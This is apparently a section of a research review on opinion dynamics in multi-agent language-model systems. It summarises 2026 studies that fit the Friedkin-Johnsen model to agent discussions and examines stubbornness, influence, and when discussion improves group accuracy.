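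Nobody knows how stubborn a language model is, so estimates of its stubbornness are hard to check. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by setting the stubbornness themselves. They stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. The model turned that number into a comment about whether an imaginary town should expand its railway or keep its roads, then estimated in a separate step how strongly the comment favoured rail. Finally, a formula with the same two pulls as the Friedkin-Johnsen model updated each listener's number.

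The researchers ran groups of 20 agents for 20 rounds with four language models. They then calculated how stubborn each listener must have been, using the speaker's true opinion instead of the estimate from the comment. If the comments conveyed opinions perfectly, the calculated stubbornness would equal the value the researchers had set. The table shows their results converted to the usual scale from 0 to 1.

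| Stubbornness set | Stubbornness recovered, range across models |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.08–0.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.43–0.53 |
| 0.83 | 0.78–0.82 |
| 0.91 | 0.88–0.90 |

The recovered stubbornness values were in the right order for every language model, but they were all too low. Comments tended to make the speaker's opinion seem further from the listener's than it was. Listeners therefore moved more than the speaker's true opinion would justify, and seemed less stubborn than they were. Because a formula updates the opinions, the experiment tests how well text conveys opinions, not how stubborn language models are by themselves.

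In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, small misreadings can also cause drift. Suppose every listener has susceptibility $a$ and hears the group's average as $\delta$ lower than it is. The average then settles $a\delta/(1-a)$ below where it started. If each agent's stubbornness, $1-a$, is 0.03, a misreading of 0.01 lowers the average by about a third of the scale from 0 to 1. If stubbornness is 0.83, the same misreading lowers the average by only 0.002, because each agent's first opinion keeps pulling the average back.

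Akbar and colleagues found that stubborn agents at the extreme positions protected a group's average from errors in communication. Groups with a stubbornness of 0.03 started with an average of 0.50. They ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, whose exaggerations in the two directions largely cancelled. The average fell to 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, whose misreadings mostly favoured roads. When stubborn agents held the extreme positions, the final opinions stayed close to the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions, which explained 93 to 99 percent of their variation.

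### Which agents gain influence

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, ask what makes one agent more influential than another. Five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and each could see all the others' answers. The language models were GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model separately to each question, with a typical error of about 0.04 in the predicted probabilities. Each fit has 25 adjustable numbers, so the small error is not strong evidence for the model.

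The fitted values and each agent's social power varied widely from question to question. Computer scientists call a system like this a mixture of experts, because each expert's weight depends on the question. With fixed parameters, each agent would keep the same weight on every question.

Bause and colleagues could identify the most influential agent about 90 percent of the time, largely from the agents' first answers, so noise can't explain all of the variation. Some of it may still be noise from fitting so many numbers to short discussions. The best predictor of influence was confidence, measured by how strongly an agent concentrated its probabilities on a few options. Confidence relative to the other agents mattered more than its absolute level.

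The researchers told some agents to act as a doctor or a mathematician and others as a careless student. These roles also affected the agents' influence, which suggests that agents respond to how confident another agent seems. Agents that agreed with the others early on had more influence too, and agents whose answers matched the majority's were more likely to keep them. Confident agents were generally more stubborn. The most stubborn agents in a group tended to have the most influence, while accuracy was less strongly linked to influence.

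The groups usually reached consensus, which Bause and colleagues note is unexpected under the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Consensus can occur in the model if only one agent is stubborn, in which case everyone adopts that agent's first answer, whether or not it is right. Abedini and colleagues likewise find, in theory and in experiments, that a single stubborn agent can sway a whole group.

### When influence improves the answers

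Suppose one agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the other four give it 0.1 and all give 0.6 to the same wrong answer. Averaging their first answers gives the right one 0.26 and the wrong one about 0.49. The group gets the question right if the confident agent persuades the others, but if the confident agent is wrong, the same process changes four correct answers to wrong ones.

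Bause and colleagues make this precise with a weighted version of the diversity prediction theorem. Let $x_j$ be agent $j$'s power on a question and $r_j$ its expected squared error, given the first answers, and let $D$ be the squared spread of those answers, weighted by power. The expected squared error of the group's average is then

$$\sum_j x_j r_j - D$$

Giving more power to accurate agents reduces the first term, but concentrating power usually reduces $D$ as well. Changing the weights from question to question therefore beats fixed weights only if the gain from following more accurate agents exceeds the loss of diversity.

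The researchers used three sets of questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and CommonsenseQA. For each set, they paired each of three language models with each of four styles of instruction, which gave 12 settings. They compared the group's accuracy after discussion with the accuracy of two averages of the first answers. One average used equal weights, and the other used fixed weights chosen to perform well across all the questions. The table shows the differences in accuracy, averaged over the 12 settings.

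| Questions | Change from equal weights (percentage points) | Settings improved | Change from fixed weights (percentage points) | Settings improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 12 | +1.3 | 11 |
| BBQ | +0.8 | 9 | 0.0 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.1 | 5 | −0.6 | 1 |

Discussion helped consistently only on MMLU-Pro. Many of the differences are within their margins of error, and the settings use the same questions, so they are not 12 independent tests. The fixed weights also had an advantage, because the researchers chose them using the same questions.

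Even the gains on MMLU-Pro may not come entirely from giving the right agents more influence, because the agents also exchanged reasons and had several chances to reconsider. In Pokharel and Dantu's diagnoses, the correct answer sometimes ended up with a higher probability than any agent had first given it, which no weighted average of the first answers could produce.
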